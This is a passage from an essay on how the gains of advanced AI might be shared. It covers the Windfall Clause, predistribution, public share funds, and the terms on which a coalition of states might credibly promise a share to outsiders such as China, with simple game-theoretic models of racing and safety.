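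Another proposal is a patent pool, in which owners license their inventions together, as drug companies have done for some life-saving medicines. The analogy is imperfect because a manufacturer with a licence and the formula can often make a drug, but AI developers rarely release everything needed to reproduce a model, and a licence supplies neither the missing details nor the chips. The workshop also proposed that Global Majority countries lead a review of AI's actual benefits and harms in those countries, and that countries with the same practical need, such as computing power or training, form coalitions.

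The debate over dependence continued in 2026. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), including Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin initiative, ask the G7, a group of rich democracies, for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. Such a guarantee would answer the worry about coercion if a poor country could enforce it against a G7 government, but that would be hard to do. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) instead examine how countries could finance computing power, data and algorithms for their own AI ecosystems.

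### Spreading ownership and skills early

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, one of Dennis's co-authors, think the Windfall Clause acts too late. By the time it requires large payments, the company may be powerful enough to overturn or ignore the contract, and a company that no longer needs many workers has less reason to compromise with them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they argue instead for predistribution, which means spreading ownership and capability early to prevent extreme inequality.

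Huang and Manning also think governments would probably split, regulate or even nationalise a company before it grew large enough for the Clause to take effect. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the government later broke it up. A company with profits of 1% of world output would be far larger.

Their proposals include giving more people an economic share in AI companies, pooling computing power, investing in internet access, and developing tools that extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. Several of these also appear in Dennis and colleagues' scheme, so predistribution differs from other benefit sharing more in when it happens than in the policies it uses.

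Signing the Windfall Clause early costs a company little, but somebody has to pay for computing power and internet cables now. Huang and Manning concede that some measures could temporarily slow growth. They also say that redistribution may still be necessary and that predistribution would complement it.

The value of early help depends on whether people can still earn a living alongside AI. If they can, skills and tools given today will stay useful. If AI does nearly everything better and more cheaply, only ownership will still bring an income. One weakness of giving people shares directly is that those who need money soonest are likely to sell first. A fund that holds the shares for them would avoid this.

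### Public funds that own AI shares

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes a case for public ownership at the national level, using a model of when AI profits become large and accessible enough to pay for broad transfers. In the model, raising the public's claim on those profits from a low level to a moderate 33% can substitute for a substantial advance in AI itself, while going from there to full nationalisation adds less. Governments can make such claims through ownership and investment returns as well as taxes, as they do in Singapore and Abu Dhabi. Predistribution by opening AI markets to more competitors may be fairer, but in the model it can shrink the profits available for sharing.

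A national fund has no particular reason to pay foreigners. Dennis and colleagues describe an international one, adapted from a 2024 proposal for an "AI Growth Bond", in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow as AI companies became more valuable, which is presumably also when AI would disrupt the most jobs, so it would work as a kind of insurance.

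Such a fund could receive money without waiting for a windfall. NVIDIA would owe about $1.8 billion under the Clause on its projected profit for this financial year, while the owner of 1% of its shares has a claim on about $3 billion of the same pre-tax profit. The fund would receive less than that, because taxes come out first and companies pay only part of their earnings as dividends. Buying the shares would also cost tens of billions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation got its shares in OpenAI without raising that much money, but those shares do not entitle anyone abroad to a dividend.

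*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. The money would cross borders to support research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. If it came from donors' budgets, however, it would not automatically rise with AI profits. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could receive dividends that rose with profits, but the companies' home states could tax the dividends or freeze the shares.

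## A coalition's promise to outsiders, China included

A home state can tax or freeze what a company owes to foreigners, but the company and the state are at least different parties. If a coalition of states built AGI itself, it could cancel its own promise to share the gains. Several authors have still proposed such promises, on quite different terms.

### The offers so far

Four years after the Windfall Clause, its lead author proposed a bargain between states in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). The United States and its allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, would adopt common safety rules for the most advanced AI, share its benefits, and together deny chips to states that refused the rules. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, reserved computing power and cash, and would go mainly to poorer members. Outsiders would get a share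 by joining. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but warns that if China builds its own chip industry, the scheme would be much weaker without China as a member.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As its adversaries became more isolated, they would eventually do better to accept the same offer and stop competing. Amodei also hopes that AI which dictators cannot censor will help dissidents undermine them, so a Chinese leader might reasonably conclude that the benefits included a tool for removing the Communist Party from power.

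Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the American government to take charge of AGI development and lead a coalition of democracies. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, uses nuclear power as the precedent. The United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for rules against the spread of weapons, and ultimately backed those rules with its military power.

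Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, gives the most specific terms. It models the project on Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, eight other founders would hold 15% between them, and later investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Half of this 10% would be divided equally among those countries and half in proportion to population. They could also buy access to some models, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

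On these terms, China's free share would be a little under 1% of the equity, nearly all of it because of its population. China could buy more by joining as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make that more likely. But the founders could take the free share away, because amending the treaty requires two-thirds of the votes, votes are allocated by equity, and the founders together hold 67%. The treaty is also an interim one, which the members would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

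A coalition need not include the United States. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose one for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with strengths in AI but too little money and computing power to keep up alone. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models they built together. The proposal promises non-members no share, although some could take part as research partners. Abecassis and colleagues hope the partnership will be a "global public good", and they expect governments with differing interests to find it harder than a single state would to withhold technology from everyone else. They may be right, but that expectation gives outsiders no claim to the technology. The blueprint also lists a stronger position relative to non-participating countries among the benefits of membership.

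### How a coalition's promise differs from a company's

| | Company's Windfall Clause | Coalition's promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who enforces it | A court, if the distributor sues | No court with power over the members; outsiders can only retaliate |
| What triggers payment | Annual profit above a set share of gross world product | No agreed event; Forethought would share the project's profits |
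| Is the likely winner known? | Ideally not, when companies sign | To a large extent, since the leading states form the coalition |
| What the promiser gains | Goodwill, easier hiring, less hostile governments | Fewer rival projects, thefts and attacks |
| Who receives | People or charities worldwide, through a distributor | Mostly governments that follow the coalition's rules |

Profit is a poor trigger for a coalition's promise to share its gains, because a coalition that used AGI mainly for its armies and public services might report no profit and owe nothing. The promise could instead take effect when AGI arrives, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened. Forethought would leave this decision to a committee of experts if necessary.

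A coalition would also find it harder than a company to promise early, while it still seemed unlikely to have large gains to share. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing power in October 2025 and China about 15%, so an American-led coalition would already expect to build AGI first.

On the other hand, the coalition would be paying a rival to hold back, so it would have a reason to keep paying for as long as the rival could start again. A company that has signed the Clause gains nothing further by paying, except that it stays out of court.

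### Benefits and power

Much of what a coalition could share would leave the balance of power roughly as it was. It could send money or medicines, or give monitored access to a model one to three generations behind its best, which it could slow down, filter or switch off. Power sharing markedly changes the balance, and would include giving outsiders a copy of the best model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), offensive military technology, or a veto over how the coalition uses AGI. The distinction is not sharp, because a very large payment that the giver cannot take back also makes the receiver more powerful.

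A poor country without an AGI programme risks little by accepting ordinary benefits, but a rival would have to give up its own programme, which is its main protection. Suppose China closed its programme in return for money and access to American models. Once its researchers had dispersed, the coalition could withdraw the money and access, and China would have no programme to fall back on. China might even consider an attack on the coalition's data centres less risky than accepting the deal. A rival may therefore insist on power sharing, which would give it some leverage if the coalition broke its promise.

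Forethought proposes safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, which could be unlocked only if two-thirds of them agreed. Outsiders are just as exposed to a US seizure, and to a betrayal by all nine founders together, but they would have no power to shut down the data centres and would hold no part of the model.

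The coalition has the opposite worry, that a recipient will defect. O'Keefe points out that a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, so any sharing arrangement needs to be robust to defection. The coalition could share only benefits it can take back, but these would poorly compensate a rival for giving up a programme it could not quickly rebuild.

### Tools for making a promise believable

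A coalition could earn trust by keeping smaller promises first, but rich countries' record on foreign aid is not encouraging. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded it. Aid is an imperfect comparison for promises to a rival, because the target was never binding and donors get less from aid than a coalition would get from a rival's restraint. The comparison fits poor outsiders better, because they have no AGI programme to give up and would depend on the coalition's goodwill much as aid recipients do now.

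Inspection helps when a promise concerns conduct that is hard to observe, such as not training a certain kind of model. An international body could inspect data centres as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, or the parties could check one another. Promises of money need less inspection, since a state knows whether it has been paid. A promise of military protection is harder to judge before the protection is needed.

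Two sides that distrust each other could also begin with small, reversible steps. China could halt its most advanced work but keep its laboratories and staff, then restart if the coalition stopped paying. This works only while the threat to restart is credible, and that threat would weaken every month if the coalition kept developing AI during the halt.

A treaty ratified by national legislatures would be harder to abandon than a leader's word, but countries can still withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. The coalition could also place money in escrow with a neutral party, which would pay it to the rival if the coalition broke the agreement. But escrow deters cheating only if the deposit is worth more than the coalition would gain by cheating, and that gain might be control of the world's most powerful technology.

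All these tools work only if the coalition would be worse off for breaking its promise. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that it could break any agreement without consequences, would not need to worry about lost trade or a forfeited deposit. Inspectors could still report the breach, but nobody could punish it. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two might be enough, perhaps even a few months, because advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and disable its missiles. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led force destroy a huge Iraqi army while losing 292 of its own soldiers.

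Nobody knows whether AGI would give anyone such an advantage. But the expectation alone might lead a rival to refuse a deal that both sides would otherwise want.

Some commitments might survive even then. The coalition could not easily take back hospitals already built or money already spent. Its members would also find it harder to break the agreement if the AI refused to help them. Forethought proposes that the project's rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country. But outsiders would need some way to check that the AI would refuse, and that the coalition had not retrained it afterwards.

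### When a rival would do better to stop

The value of the coalition's promise to a rival depends on how likely the rival thinks the coalition is to keep it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs it 5. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. The coalition promises it 30 if it stops. If the rival thinks the coalition will pay with probability *p*, the promise is worth 30*p*, which is more than racing is worth only if *p* is above 50%.

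Suppose the coalition shares technology as a sign of good faith, and this raises the rival's chance of winning to 30%. Racing becomes worth 25, so the rival must be more than 83% sure of payment before it will stop. Sharing has made the promise less attractive, but it has also given the coalition a stronger reason to keep its word, because the rival is now more dangerous if it returns to the race. Whether sharing helps depends on which effect is larger.

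The example leaves out the danger of the race itself. If racing also adds a 10% chance of a disaster worth −50 to the rival, racing is worth 10 instead of 15, and a belief of just over 33% is enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines this kind of danger in a contest between a leading state and a lagging one, where each can move faster by taking less care and a disaster would harm both. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge and the laggard agrees not to compete.

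Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach an encouraging result for companies. They extend a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each company has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. If the companies know one another's capabilities, a leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high.

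A Windfall Clause makes losing less painful, because some of the winner's money goes to causes that the losers also value. Let τ be the fraction of the prize that the winner donates, and let *d* be how bad the companies consider such a donation, again as a fraction of a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the winner must donate half of the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, even after accounting for the donation.

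In Bova and colleagues' main case, two companies choose a clause before either knows who is ahead. Both gain by pledging the whole windfall if they consider donating it no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. More competitors or greater enmity make a clause attractive in more cases.

These results depend on the assumptions that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that the winner pays, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hits everyone equally. A coalition might not satisfy them. If its lead were so large that it would choose full safety anyway, it would gain nothing in the model by promising a share. If it thought it could survive a disaster better than others, it would have less reason to slow down.

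Once the leader in the example has won safely, it also has a reason to break the clause, because it gets 1 by keeping everything and only 0.9 by donating half. The model assumes that it donates anyway. Bova and colleagues describe the clause as credible because they find that companies would rarely want to leave it as they learn who is ahead. They acknowledge, however, that a winner might become powerful enough to renege, which is also the main reason for outsiders to doubt a coalition's promise.

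### Whether to promise China a share

The case for a promise is that China can do great damage if it expects to lose everything. It could race with less care, steal models or sabotage data centres. A credible promise of a share would give it something to lose by doing so, and might give the coalition time to slow down. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI was improving very quickly. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejects the entente strategy altogether and argues that it is against America's security interests.

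Chinese officials have said they want AI's benefits shared. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others' development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These statements also serve China's diplomacy, and none of them specifies what China would accept in return for stopping its own AI work. But if the 2023 position is sincere, a coalition that banned outsiders from training large models and paid them a small dividend would be close to what China says it opposes.

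One argument against sharing with China is that chips or models could strengthen its army and shrink the coalition's lead, leaving less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner doubts that any arms control agreement would hold in a close race, because "breakout" would be too easy and a state that fell months behind might never catch up. Paying for restraint could also lead a state to speed up its programme so that it could charge more for slowing down.

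American politics would make a generous offer to China difficult. Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founding member, and legislators who had voted for export controls might find it hard to justify paying China every year. China knows this, so it would doubt that one administration's promise would last into the next.

A coalition could offer outsiders money and narrow defensive tools, such as protection against biological weapons, at modest security risk. These might reduce outsiders' temptation to steal from the project or sabotage it, but they seem unlikely to persuade China to close its own AGI programme. An offer large enough to do that would probably have to include some control over the project, which the coalition's own voters would find hardest to accept.

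### Selling shares instead

Under an alternative called open global investment, outsiders would own part of the project from the start. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world, including rival governments, could buy their shares. Any one country might be limited to perhaps 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, force foreigners to sell or impose special taxes. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke these promises.

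Shares are attractive because property law already exists and has been tested, unlike a treaty written for AGI. Rich and influential shareholders in the host country would also resist any seizure that threatened their own investments. China could hold its shares, and the votes that came with them, before anyone knew how valuable they would become.

The model gives less to the poor, who cannot buy many shares. Even so, ownership might be less concentrated than under a purely American government project. One comparison uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, and roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The improvement is small, but governments and charities could increase it by buying shares for people who cannot afford them.

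Open investment would not end the race. The host could still ban exports of the most capable systems, so China would have reason to keep its own programme even if it expected to receive its dividends. It might also doubt that it would receive them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and a Chinese government deciding how much to invest in an American AGI company would presumably worry that its investment could be frozen too.
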